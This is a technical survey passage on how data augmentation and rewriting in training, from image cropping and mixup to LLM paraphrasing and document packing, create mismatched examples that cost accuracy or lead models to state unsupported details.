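Cropping can raise average accuracy while making some classes worse. Bouchacourt and colleagues compared five networks trained with random resized cropping with five trained without it. Across the 25 pairings, an average of 12.3% of classes had lower accuracy with cropping. Some classes lost accuracy consistently, by as much as 22 points. Some of the 12.3% will be due to chance, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so one changed answer moves a class's accuracy by two points.

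In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) lowered the minimum crop size in steps from 100% to 8% and trained 20 networks at each step. Overall accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. They also tested, class by class, the hypothesis that cropping had helped. For ResNet-50, they could reject it at 99% confidence for 26 classes (2.6%), when chance alone would produce about ten at most. The figure was 0.7% for a vision transformer and zero for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

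Balestriero and colleagues attributed the losses to mismatched pairs. They proved that if a transformation changes the correct label but training keeps the old one, a network that fits its training data perfectly must be wrong about the transformed images. The theorem fits the formulas in the previous section, but their experiments show that mismatched pairs can't be the whole explanation. Weight decay, which discourages large parameters, doesn't change any images or labels, yet by the same test it failed to help 15.3% of the classes for ResNet-50. A drop in one class's accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that its training pairs are mismatched.

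Two years later, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) traced many of the losses to the test labels in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*. They repeated the experiment and scored the networks against rechecked labels that accept any correct answer for a picture. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. Accuracy on "barn spider" still dropped from 63% to 47% under the original labels as cropping became more aggressive, but under the rechecked labels it was highest with the most aggressive cropping.

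In the losses that remained, mismatched crops from one class lowered accuracy on another. A small crop of a car photograph may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". The network learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel, so accuracy on the separate class "wheel" goes down. Inspecting only the training pairs for "wheel" would not reveal the problem, because the mismatched pairs are labeled "car".

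This explains why Balestriero and colleagues' attempt to protect the affected classes by leaving their images uncropped failed. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested this approach, average accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes fell from 53.9% to 43.0%. They then used gentler cropping on the 50 classes, such as "car", with the largest increase in images wrongly assigned to them. Accuracy on the affected classes rose to 56.3%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

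Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions on the most affected classes into four kinds:

| Kind of confusion | Approximate share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | 53% | frying pan and wok |
| Objects that appear together | 21% | academic gown and mortarboard |
| Near-synonyms | 16% | sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | bath towel and pillow |

The gown and the mortarboard are the clearest case of an unsupported target. If a crop of a graduate keeps the mortarboard but cuts out the gown, the label is still "academic gown", and the network learns to give that label to a mortarboard alone. By contrast, confusing "sunglass" with "sunglasses" is hardly an error.

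How far training images can be cropped before accuracy falls depends on what the members of a class look like. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (Angelakis and Rass, 2024) tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when cropping removed a tenth of each picture's height and width, and was near zero when it removed 43%. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4%, with 36% removed. Each run cropped every training picture by the same proportion but left the test pictures whole, so the difference in scale may explain some of the drop. A vision transformer was more robust to cropping than the convolutional networks tested.

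More recent work still finds uneven effects, though it tests several transformations together. In *Corner Cases* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained with a modern mix of transformations beat an unaugmented one on three groups of test images but did worse on the fourth, whatever the size of the object. In *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026), traditional augmentation widened the accuracy gap between majority and minority pet breeds by 15.7%, from 12.8 points to nearly 15. Neither result shows how much of the harm came from wrong labels.

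### Mixed images and blended labels

Some methods change the label along with the image. Mixup, introduced in *mixup* (2017), overlays two training images like a double exposure and blends their labels in the same proportion:

mixed image = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

mixed label = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the images, y₁ and y₂ are their labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7, mixing a cat image with a dog image gives an image labelled 70% cat and 30% dog. The paper argues that this encourages a network's predictions to change steadily between one example and another, which makes the predictions less erratic on unfamiliar inputs.

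The blended label is wrong where the truth does not follow a straight line between the two examples. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) has a small worked case. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and each target is the square of its input, so the targets are 1, 0 and 1. An equal mixture of the two outer points has an input of 0 and a target of 1, yet the real data give 0 a target of 0. Averaged over all mixtures of −1 and 1, the blended target is too high by

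E[1 − (2λ − 1)²] = 2/3

A model that fits all three original points perfectly is therefore no longer the best solution once mixup is added.

*GenLabel* (2022) examines a similar conflict between classes and proposes relabelling the mixtures using generative models. According to *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021), a sufficiently flexible classifier trained with mixup still minimises the error on the original data under mild conditions, though the paper constructs an example where it does not.

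CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and sets the label by area. If the rectangle comes from a train photograph and covers 40% of a picture of a cat, the label becomes 60% cat and 40% train. If that rectangle contains only sky, the correct label is still 100% cat, and the network learns to treat sky as evidence of a train. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out this fault in *IPF-RDA* and suggest a fix. Their software first finds the pixels where small changes are most likely to alter a classifier's answer. It then pastes over a less important part of the first image and weights the two labels by the importance of what each image contributes, so a patch of sky counts for little.

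As with cropping, the added variety still helps when labels are imperfect. In experiments by Yun and colleagues, adding CutMix to ReLabel raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 78.9% to 80.2%.

### Labels from a teacher that sees the same crop

Blended labels are a type of soft label, which spreads probability over several classes. A trained network can also supply soft labels, which can reflect what is in the picture. Bagherinezhad and colleagues first trained a network on crops with the usual labels. They then trained a second network on crops labelled by the first, and sometimes repeated the process. The second network's loss is the average log loss from the previous section, with the first network's probabilities in place of the real frequencies.

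The teacher and the student receive the same crop. Unlike the teacher that was given the door that hid the reward, this one has no extra information, so its target depends only on that crop. Some crops of dough and butternut squash look almost identical. For these, the teacher divides its probability among "dough", "butternut squash" and a few other foods, which is the correct target because the picture could show any of them.

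ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.7% to 76.5% after one round of relabelling by another ResNet-50. AlexNet, an older network, went from 57.9% to 61.4% in four rounds. Longer training with the original labels did not produce the same gains. Developers of small networks usually avoid very small crops because such crops reduce accuracy, but Bagherinezhad and colleagues found that these networks could benefit from them once a teacher had corrected the labels. They conclude that wrong labels had been a main cause of the lost accuracy. Not all of the gain comes from correcting the labels on crops, because soft labels also carry information about which classes resemble each other.

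The quality of a teacher's labels depends on the quality of the teacher. A teacher that has memorised its training photographs may recognise the one a crop came from and repeat the original label. When Yun and colleagues generated ReLabel's grids with a weaker classifier, ResNet-50 reached 76.1% accuracy, below the 77.5% it reached with the original labels.

The choice of target can determine whether augmentation helps. *Equally Critical* (2025) compared several ways of assigning targets. With the traditional method and few images per class, random resized cropping helped, but colour changes, mixup and CutMix did not. With one of the alternatives, all of these transformations helped, regardless of the number of images.

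### From wrong labels to invented details

Mismatched pairs can teach a captioning model to invent content, because it writes sentences. They can also teach a classifier to pick the wrong class, but it can't make up anything new because it picks from a fixed list. The classification experiments therefore show only wrong labels, and the evidence of invention comes from the captioning experiments.

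A transformation is also more likely to make a detailed caption inaccurate. The caption for the first section's photograph of limousines under a monorail track mentions a white and black monorail, three limousines, a van beside a small bus, and a hotel with "SAHARA" written down its side. The label "monorail" would still be correct after most crops, but almost any crop would remove something the full caption mentions. Shrinking the picture keeps everything in view but can make the hotel's name unreadable. Radiology reports can have the same problem when they mention earlier scans that the model does not receive. Some models will even describe an image when they haven't been given one.

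KnowAda, the method that changed "three limousines" to "vehicles", looks for details that a small model can't make out even in the full picture. Yanuka and colleagues use it before training, as follows:

1. A language model reads the caption and writes questions that it answers, such as "What kind of vehicle is visible in the image?"
2. The model due for training looks at the image and answers each question several times.
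3. A language model compares the answers with the caption. The share of wrong answers is the question's difficulty.
4. If the difficulty is above a chosen threshold, a language model removes or softens that detail in the caption.

The threshold makes a big difference. In the worked example, the small model identified the monorail in six tries out of ten, so its difficulty was 40%. A threshold of 50% keeps the word "monorail" in the caption, but the 20% threshold used in the main experiments would remove it. At 20%, the human-written captions had about six details too many on average, and removing them shortened the captions from 122 words to a little over 80.

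Yanuka and colleagues then trained models on the original and the adapted captions and had people check the models' captions against the images. For LLaVA-7B, training on the adapted captions instead of the originals reduced the share of statements that contradicted the image from 33.4% to 17.1%. But it also reduced coverage, the share of details in the reference captions that the model's captions mentioned, by about a third, from 48.1% to 31.8%.

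It also wrote much less, 55 words per caption instead of 109, so the probing may not have been necessary. Yanuka and colleagues tested this by removing details at random instead of by difficulty. An automatic rater, which is stricter than the human ones, found contradictions in 47.2% of statements after training on the original captions, 34.7% after random removal and 33.7% after KnowAda. Random removal therefore achieved more than nine-tenths of KnowAda's improvement. Coverage was slightly better with KnowAda, at 25.8% against 23.9%. Yanuka and colleagues take the difference between the two methods as evidence that unknown details are harmful, but it is evidence of only a small effect. Most of the improvement seems to come from teaching the model to attempt fewer details, regardless of which ones are removed.

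The results for another model, PaliGemma, fit this reading. Its captions stayed about the same length after training on the adapted data, and its human-rated contradiction rate fell only from 20.4% to 18.3%, a difference of roughly four statements out of the 175 or so checked per model. Still, it matters how the captions are shortened. Cutting whole sentences from the training captions gave a worse balance of accuracy and coverage than KnowAda did at any threshold.

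Newer models have the same difficulty with detailed human captions. In *ReflectCAP*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of them on 9,647 human-written captions from the same collection that Yanuka and colleagues used. For comparison, they trained the models on captions that their own system generated for the same images. The system has a model describe about 30 images and compares its descriptions with human captions to find what the model tends to invent or miss. It summarizes these tendencies in short notes that guide the model when it describes new images. The resulting captions can be detailed without going far beyond what the model can see.

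| Model and training captions | Accurate statements | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B, no fine-tuning | 64.1% | 54.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B, human captions | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B, ReflectCAP captions | 66.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no fine-tuning | 68.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, human captions | 57.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ReflectCAP captions | 69.9% | 63.5% |

Training on human captions made both models less accurate and hardly changed their coverage. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of inaccurate statements rose from 31.7% to 42.9%. The captions were true, and a person looking at the images could have confirmed them, but the models learned from them to write at a level of detail they could not back up.

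This is better evidence than KnowAda's that the fit between caption and model matters, because the models trained on ReflectCAP captions became more accurate while also covering more, so saying less can't explain the gain in accuracy. But the generated captions also resemble a model's own writing, which may make them easier to learn from for reasons unrelated to the model's visual ability.

Accuracy can also fall without any training. When Min and colleagues instead put three human-written captions in the prompt as examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 68.3% to 49.9%, a bigger drop than fine-tuning had caused. The stronger GPT-4.1-mini fell only from 83.6% to 81.9%, and its captions covered more of each image. Both models copied the detailed style of the examples, but GPT-4.1-mini could recognize more of the details in the images.

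## Paraphrases and machine rewrites that change the meaning

Developers reword training text, much as they crop photographs, because each new version gives them another example with almost no effort. Cropping can only remove things from a picture or change how large they look, but software that rewords text can also add claims, reverse them or make them sound more certain, often by changing a single word.

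### Three ways to reword a sentence

The simplest method edits words by rule. Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which dates from 2019, replaces some words with synonyms, inserts others, swaps pairs of words and deletes words at random. Suppose a developer uses it on film reviews labelled positive or negative. Deleting "far" from "The film was far too long" leaves the review negative, but deleting "not" from "The film was not boring" makes a positive review negative while its label stays positive. If the software deletes each word with a probability of 10%, it mislabels about a tenth of the reviews that depend on a "not" in this way. Swaps can also change the meaning, for example by turning "Kenya beat Ghana" into "Ghana beat Kenya".

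Back-translation means translating a sentence into another language and back. "The food was awful" might return as "The meal was terrible", and a sentiment label would still fit. But translation can lose details that the other language doesn't require. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so when software translates "She approved the dam" into Turkish and back, one sentence at a time, nothing in the Turkish shows which English pronoun to use. If the sentence returns as "He approved the dam", the target "yes" is now wrong for the question "Did a woman approve the dam?"

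Language models can restructure whole passages, and their fluency makes their mistakes harder to spot. Some rewrites preserve the meaning, as when "The storm delayed 40 flights" becomes "Forty flights ran late because of the storm." But if a developer asks for a clearer version of "The drug may cause drowsiness, according to its maker", the model might write "The drug causes drowsiness." This drops the hedge "may", which presented the effect as only possible, and the attribution to the drug's maker.

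### One paraphrase, several tasks

A paraphrase can preserve the correct label for one task but not for another. For example, a model might rewrite "Officials said the earthquake may have damaged at least 40 homes in Arica" as "The earthquake damaged 40 homes in northern Chile."

| Task | Original target | Still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the topic | natural disasters | yes |
| Does the sentence imply "The earthquake damaged homes"? | undetermined | no, it now does |
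| Who reported the damage? | officials | no, the sentence no longer gives a source |
| Which city had the damage? | Arica | no, the sentence names only a region |
| Could the number be higher than 40? | yes | no, "at least" has gone |

The question in the second row tests entailment, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. This paraphrase could be used safely for sorting news by topic, but it would teach an entailment model to treat a plain statement as uncertain.

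Rewording the target in a training pair leads to unsupported assertions more directly than rewording the input. If software changes "may have damaged" to "damaged" in a summary but not in the article, the model learns to report possibilities as facts. Making the change only in the article teaches the model to add caution that the article lacks.

### How often the meaning changes

Some developers trust that a model told to paraphrase will preserve the meaning. *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) argues that labels remain correct because the language model understands the sentence and is told only to paraphrase it. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025), which compares methods for emotion classification, recommends paraphrasing on the grounds that it keeps the meaning. The prompt in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026),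 a benchmark of such methods, instructs the model to keep the meaning and emotional tone exactly. Relying on the instruction is reasonable for emotion labels, since few rewordings turn joy into anger, but it is riskier for tasks that depend on a number or a word like "may".

In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 paraphrase sentences from a test of gender stereotypes, then had human annotators judge 4,452 paraphrases. Each prompt asked for one narrow kind of change, such as replacing only the prepositions. A paraphrase was valid if it followed the instruction, sounded natural and kept the meaning. The last two columns below show the share of invalid paraphrases multiplied by the share of errors that the annotators attributed to a change of meaning.

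| Kind of change | Valid, GPT-4o | Valid, DeepSeek | Meaning changed, GPT-4o | Meaning changed, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 82% | 65% | 2% | 2% |
| Synonyms | 77% | 62% | 9% | 20% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 33% | 39% | 21% | 11% |
| More formal style | 92% | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| African American English | 72% | 76% | 0% | 1% |

The calculated figures are rough, and may be too low because each invalid paraphrase counts under only one kind of error. Still, they suggest that the risk varies widely with the kind of rewording. Swapping in synonyms was among the riskier changes, even though it leaves the structure of a sentence alone. In one paraphrase, a family's need for "a new roommate" became a need for "a novel lodger", and their interested friends became "fascinated".

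Changing a single preposition can also change the meaning, as when "an engineering candidate for a software company" became a candidate "from" one. Chataigner and colleagues built automatic filters to catch such errors, but people had judged a third of the synonym paraphrases that passed the filter to be invalid.

Other checks have found fewer problems. For *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), native speakers of several languages reviewed a sample of 90 model-written paraphrases of stereotypes and accepted between 91.2% and 97.5%, depending on the language.

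People do not always agree on what counts as a change of meaning. In Chataigner and colleagues' data, one annotator accepted a change from "missed a lot of work" to "avoided a lot of work" and another did not. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports the same difficulty with scientific claims that language models had polished. The annotators agreed that the meaning rarely changed but disagreed about which claims had changed. Some of the prompts asked for a more cautious tone, which a human reader might see as a matter of style. Those rewrites had a consistent effect on the tested models' estimates of how likely the evidence was to support a claim.

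A rewriter can lose more details from a longer text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examined 91,953 rewrites of scientific abstracts by 23 versions of language models. The rewrites' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, stayed close to those of the originals. But the rewrites had lost some numerals and capitalised terms, and how many varied by model version. Some of these losses are harmless, as when "12" becomes "twelve". But if a rewrite drops the number of patients in a trial and the target still includes it, the pair is mismatched despite a high similarity score.

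A better check is whether the original target still fits the new wording. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to paraphrase multiple-choice questions and discarded any paraphrase with a similarity score below 0.80. A second model then checked that the original answer options still made sense. Four questions had fewer than five acceptable paraphrases, so the researchers wrote the rest by hand.

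### When the text says more than the target

In *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*, Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber (2024) measured the effect of training on texts that contain facts their targets omit. Relation extraction turns text into triples such as (Alan Bean, birth date, March 15, 1932). To get more training data, developers can start from a triple and have a language model write a sentence around it. The model sometimes adds a fact, such as the population of a city when the triple contains only the fact that Ted lives there. Rogulsky and colleagues call an added fact relevant if the extraction model should report facts of that kind, because the target then wrongly omits it.

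In one study, researchers trained an extraction model on each of several versions of the WebNLG dataset and tested the resulting models on clean data. Precision is the share of extracted triples that are correct, and recall is the share of correct triples that the model finds.

| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| One triple deleted from every target that had at least two | 91.4% | 73.9% |
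| Text from another example added, target unchanged | 93.1% | 73.0% |
| Irrelevant facts added by Llama 2, target unchanged | 92.6% | 91.0% |

Only the last row involves text that a language model made up, and it did little harm. Rogulsky and colleagues created the relevant "hallucinations" themselves by deleting triples or joining texts. They also compared two versions of a dataset of 3,053 longer documents. The older annotations list an average of 12.5 triples per document, and the revised ones list 28.1. Training on the older version instead of the revised one lowered recall from 68.8% to 29.6% but raised precision from 89.9% to 94.9%. The two versions may differ in other ways too, so the WebNLG results are more reliable.

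In all these experiments, the main damage was that models missed facts, as we would expect from the formula for the best predictor. The study did not test the opposite pairs, where the target contains something the input lacks.

In *Mitigating Fine-Grained Hallucination by Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models with Caption Rewrites*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) took 500 captioned images and had ChatGPT extract the nouns, verbs and adjectives from each caption. ChatGPT then wrote five new captions around those words without seeing the image, so any detail it added was a guess. Four models fine-tuned on the new captions got better at answering yes-or-no questions about what was in a picture, even though such captions might be expected to teach models to guess. MiniGPT-4's combined precision and recall score improved by 7% on one test and 10% on a more detailed one. The smallest gains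 were 1.3% and 3.7%.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Some of the models had been answering "yes" to most questions, and the extra training made them do so less often. Yes-or-no questions also don't measure what a model invents when it writes its own captions. The main comparison was with the same models before the extra training, so the gain might come from more training on good captions.

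Paraphrasing training targets does not always help, even when the paraphrases are good. *Beyond a Single Reference* (2026) added paraphrased targets to the training data for a sign language translation system, and the system's performance did not measurably improve.

### From web page to pretraining text

Developers of large language models now rewrite billions of words of text for training. Good text is limited, and a model trained too many times on the same pages starts to memorise them. Rewriting presents the same facts in new wording.

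In pretraining, the model learns to predict the rewrite and may never see the source page. If the rewriter added a claim, nothing distinguishes it from the claims in the source, and training makes the model more likely to repeat it. The added claim should then be judged by whether it is true, because there is no separate input that could support it.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how the developers rewrote factual text:

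1. They wrote prompts that asked a language model for faithful rewrites in various styles and from various perspectives.
2. They split long documents into segments, because models tend to cut long outputs short.
3. The model rewrote the segments in order, with context from the rest of the document, and software joined the results.
4. A fidelity check compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source.

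The developers also turned mathematical documents into "learning notes" and translated some from other languages into English. They describe the fidelity check as an initial quality control, but do not say how similar a passage had to be to pass or how many failed. They list keeping facts accurate and limiting hallucinations among the method's open problems.

Other developers give the rewriter more freedom. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ReWire, a method for salvaging web pages that quality filters would normally discard. ReWire prompts Llama 3.3 70B to work out what each page is for, plan as an expert would, and write an improved version that is no shorter than the original. A classifier then keeps the top 10% of the results. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriter may fill gaps and add new knowledge.

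In one example, Llama rewrote a spam page that repeats the phrase "insert excel into onenote" among strings of random words. The result was a tidy guide with three numbered methods, which states that a spreadsheet pasted into OneNote appears as a static image. Nothing on the page supports any of the steps. Llama either drew them from its own training data or made them up, so a model trained on the guide learns from Llama's output rather than from the content of the page.

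Additions can be harder to notice when the rewrite stays close to its source. Nguyen and colleagues also show a garbled article about surgery without blood transfusions, as an example of a rewrite that is highly similar to the original. The rewrite adds the medical claim that such surgery "decreases the risk of transfusion-related complications". It also weakens a prediction. The article says that bloodless treatment will become an option for more people, but the rewrite says only that its use "is expected to expand".

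### What the fidelity checks can miss

Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, trained a small model to rewrite pages more faithfully. The model earned one reward for improving a page's quality and three for keeping a similar meaning, the same layout and a length of at most 1.25 times the original. When they checked 30,000 pages, about 95% of the key points had survived. The model omitted up to 92% fewer key points than methods that relied on prompts alone.

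This check looks for the source's points in the rewrite, so it can detect points that the rewriter dropped or contradicted, but not a new claim such as the one about complications. The reward for similar meaning has a different weakness. It is all-or-nothing, so once a rewrite passes a score of 0.65, being more faithful earns no extra reward, and changing "may cause" to "causes" in a long passage would barely affect the score.

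*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) compares a system's rewrites with their sources using two measures of similarity and a check on names. On one of the similarity measures, rewrites of 1,000 documents scored an average of 0.94. The names check measures how many of the people, places and organisations in a source remain after the system changes the source's format, so it is again better at detecting losses than additions.

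Checking rewrites for truth would catch false additions, but the checker is usually another language model. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a language model checked 10,000 synthetic documents from each of two experiments and found factual errors in 15.1% of those from the smaller experiment and 8.7% of those from the larger one. Excluding the documents with nothing to check, about a third of the total, raises the error rates to 23% and 13%. Real web pages had fewer errors. The system writes new documents instead of closely rewording existing ones, so faithful rewriting probably produces fewer errors.

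*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) found in a test on 200 passages that judges also do better when they can see the original, which is a reason to keep the source page on file with its rewrite. The developers of *Limite 1B* (2026), a small model for mathematics, found it impractical to check all their training text, so they had a language model judge random samples. For documents with questions and answers, they also had the answer worked out again independently and compared the two answers.

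### Better scores and an unmeasured risk

The benefits of rewriting are easier to document. The Kimi K2 developers trained an early version of their model on Wikipedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rewrites. In the actual pipeline, they rewrote each collection at most twice.

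Adding ReWire's texts to good web pages raised average scores on 22 tasks by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points for models with about 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Rewrites alone did worse than the good web pages alone. Nguyen and colleagues also checked for harm to factual knowledge and found an improvement. The largest model's score on a set of knowledge tests rose from 51.3% to 54.3%, and its accuracy on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 23.4% to 26.6%.

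Yu and Xiong's rewrites raised average scores by 3.7% to 14.5% over original pages alone, and one of their experiments suggests that faithfulness contributes to the gain. On a scale where random guessing scores 0, a small model scored 19.0 with original pages only, 21.7 with added rewrites from the full method, and 19.5 with added rewrites from a rewriter trained without the three faithfulness rewards. Those rewards also controlled length and layout, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from keeping the meaning.

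These tests mostly measure whether a model finds the right answer. A model could improve on all of them and still state more falsehoods when it writes at length, or present more of its sources' tentative claims as fact. Researchers could test this by training two models on rewrites of the same pages, with the claims added in rewriting removed from one set, and counting the unsupported statements each model writes. None of the rewriting studies described here reports such an experiment.

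## Documents, conversations and recordings cut into pieces

The experimental evidence on truncation is better than that on cropping or paraphrasing, because researchers have pretrained some large language models on text with many cuts and others on the same text with few, then counted the unsupported details in what each model wrote. Truncation also affects almost every language model, because developers have to fit documents of all lengths into sequences of a fixed size, and the simplest way to do this cuts many documents in two.

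### How a document ends up in two sequences

In pretraining, a model might process 2,048 tokens at a time. Most web pages are shorter than that, so a sequence containing only one document would usually have space left over. Developers could fill the space with padding, blank tokens that the model learns nothing from, but the hardware would spend time processing them. The traditional solution is concatenation, in which software joins all the documents end to end, with a special token at each boundary, and cuts the result every 2,048 tokens.

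The positions of the cuts don't depend on the content. Ding and colleagues give an example program that reads its settings into a variable called "config". A cut can leave that definition in one sequence and put the variable's use in the next, where the model can't see the definition.

A cut can also remove a fact without leaving an unsupported statement behind. Suppose one sequence ends with the name and dates of a conference, and the next begins with its venue in Vienna. The text about the venue is still accurate, but nothing connects it to the conference, so the model doesn't learn where the conference takes place.

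### Packing documents whole

Many of these cuts are avoidable, since a document shorter than a sequence never needs to be cut. Ding and colleagues developed a method called Best-fit Packing, which works as follows:

1. Cut only the documents that are longer than a sequence, into full-length pieces and a remainder.
2. Sort all the pieces and whole documents from longest to shortest.
3. Place each one, uncut, in the fullest sequence that still has room for it. If none has room, start a new sequence.
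4. Fill any space left at the end with padding.

In their example, each sequence holds eight tokens, and five documents, here called A to E, have 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. Step 1 cuts A into pieces of 8 and 6. The four longest items (8, 7, 6 and 5 tokens) each start a sequence. E then fills the three tokens left after C, and D fills the two left after the 6-token piece of A.

| Sequence | Concatenation | Best-fit Packing |
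|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 8 tokens of A | first 8 tokens of A |
| 2 | last 6 of A, first 2 of B | all of B, 1 padding token |
| 3 | last 5 of B, first 3 of C | last 6 of A, all of D |
| 4 | last 2 of C, all of D, all of E, 1 padding token | all of C, all of E |

Both methods need four sequences. Concatenation cuts A, B and C, while Best-fit Packing cuts only A, which is too long for any sequence.

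The method also works at full scale. On a web collection of about a billion documents, concatenation produced roughly 260 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, and Best-fit Packing needed only 6,253 more. Packing took about three hours on a single processor thread. It is fast because the software tracks only which amounts of free space are available, at most 2,048 of them, instead of searching through millions of half-full sequences.

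### The same text with fewer cuts

Ding and colleagues pretrained pairs of models on the same data, one model with concatenation and the other with Best-fit Packing. In two pairs, each model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, with sequences of 2,048 tokens in one pair and 8,192 in the other. In a third pair, each model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens of code, in sequences of 2,048 tokens.

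| Test | Sequence length | Concatenation | Best-fit Packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with an undefined name, HumanEval | 2,048 | 5.10% | 2.41% |
| Programs with an undefined name, MBPP | 2,048 | 9.52% | 3.97% |
| Correct answers, NQ-Swap | 2,048 | 45.62% | 51.03% |
| Correct answers, NQ-Swap | 8,192 | 47.07% | 50.04% |
| XSum summaries with no detected hallucination | 2,048 | 86.20% | 85.57% |
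| XSum summaries with no detected hallucination | 8,192 | 84.50% | 85.80% |

The code models wrote 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. When the training documents had fewer cuts, the share of programs that used an undefined name fell by more than half on both sets.

Undefined names are an unusually clean measure of unsupported output. An ordinary code checker can tell, without running a program, whether it defines a name, whereas researchers usually check a summary's faithfulness with another language model, which makes mistakes. A model that writes "Monday" without evidence may also happen to be right, through luck or world knowledge, but a program that uses "config" without defining it will fail when it reaches that line. The test is also close to the suspected cause, because the cut training files contain exactly this error.

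The measure is also narrow. A forgotten import counts the same as an invented variable, and a program that misuses a properly defined function passes. But the drop doesn't seem to come from better programming in general, since the share of programs that solved their HumanEval problem rose only from 17.54% to 18.32%.

A model that writes undefined names may just be imitating the fragments it trained on. NQ-Swap tests for a worse fault, ignoring evidence that is present. Each question comes with a supporting passage in which the original answer has been replaced with a different name. For example, if the passage originally gave Paris as the site of an event, it might now give Lima, and "Lima" becomes the correct answer. A model that relies on its memory of the real event gets the question wrong. The model trained with fewer cuts followed the passage more often, which supports the argument that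 truncation in training weakens a model's use of complete inputs. The gain was 5.4 percentage points with short sequences and 3.0 with long ones, as expected, since concatenation cuts fewer documents when sequences are longer.

On ordinary reading comprehension, the largest gain with short sequences was on SQuAD, where the answers have to come from the passage. Correct answers rose from 53.86% to 61.61%. On Natural Questions, which a model can often answer from memory, the difference was less than one percentage point and not statistically significant.

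### How much of the gain comes from fewer cuts

Only Best-fit Packing used masking, which hides unrelated documents earlier in the same sequence from the model. Concatenation left them visible, as was standard practice. Ding and colleagues therefore trained another text model with concatenation and masking, using short sequences.

| Training method | Following the context | Reading comprehension | Summary overlap with reference |
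|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 40.6% | 46.7% | 12.2 |
| Concatenation with masking | 42.4% | 47.9% | 11.8 |
| Best-fit Packing with masking | 46.3% | 48.9% | 13.1 |

The first column averages NQ-Swap and a similar test. Masking accounts for about a third of the improvement in that column and about half of the improvement in reading comprehension. Ding and colleagues ran this check only on text, so masking could also account for some of the fall in undefined names.

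The results for summaries are mixed. On CNN and Daily Mail news articles, an automatic faithfulness score rose from 32.77% to 39.55% with short sequences. But the prompt asked for three sentences, and the model trained with concatenation wrote an average of 4.89, while the other model wrote 3.13. With long sequences, the summaries were closer in length and the faithfulness scores were almost equal, at 48.89% and 49.65%. Part of the gain with short sequences may therefore come from following the length instruction.

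XSum showed no gain with short sequences, and the small gain with long ones was not significant. This may be because the prompts included five sample summaries from XSum, whose reference summaries often contain details missing from the article. Both models may have followed these samples and added such details too.

Accuracy on tests of general knowledge barely changed, except on a set of difficult science questions, where it rose from 43.94% to 46.67%. On the easy questions from the same source, it stayed at about 76%. Ding and colleagues suggest that a rare fact may appear only in a document damaged by cutting, while a common fact is still intact in some other document.

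The paper reports one model for each method and setting, so its significance tests don't measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated. The direction of the results is consistent, though, and no test showed a significant loss from Best-fit Packing.

### Later comparisons

The closest replication comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In a pilot study for a coding model, *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) compares several ways of packing the training data. The researchers asked the resulting models to fix real bugs, then measured how closely each patch resembled the real fix and how many patches were empty.

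| Packing method | Documents cut | Similarity to the real fix | Empty patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 30.2% | 16.7% | 38.9% |
| Concatenation, with padding in place of a document that doesn't fit | 0% | 16.9% | 34.4% |
| Best-fit Packing | 0% | 17.8% | 36.3% |
| Best-fit Packing, overlong documents split in advance | 0% | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Best-fit Packing, overlong documents dropped | 0% | 20.8% | 24.3% |

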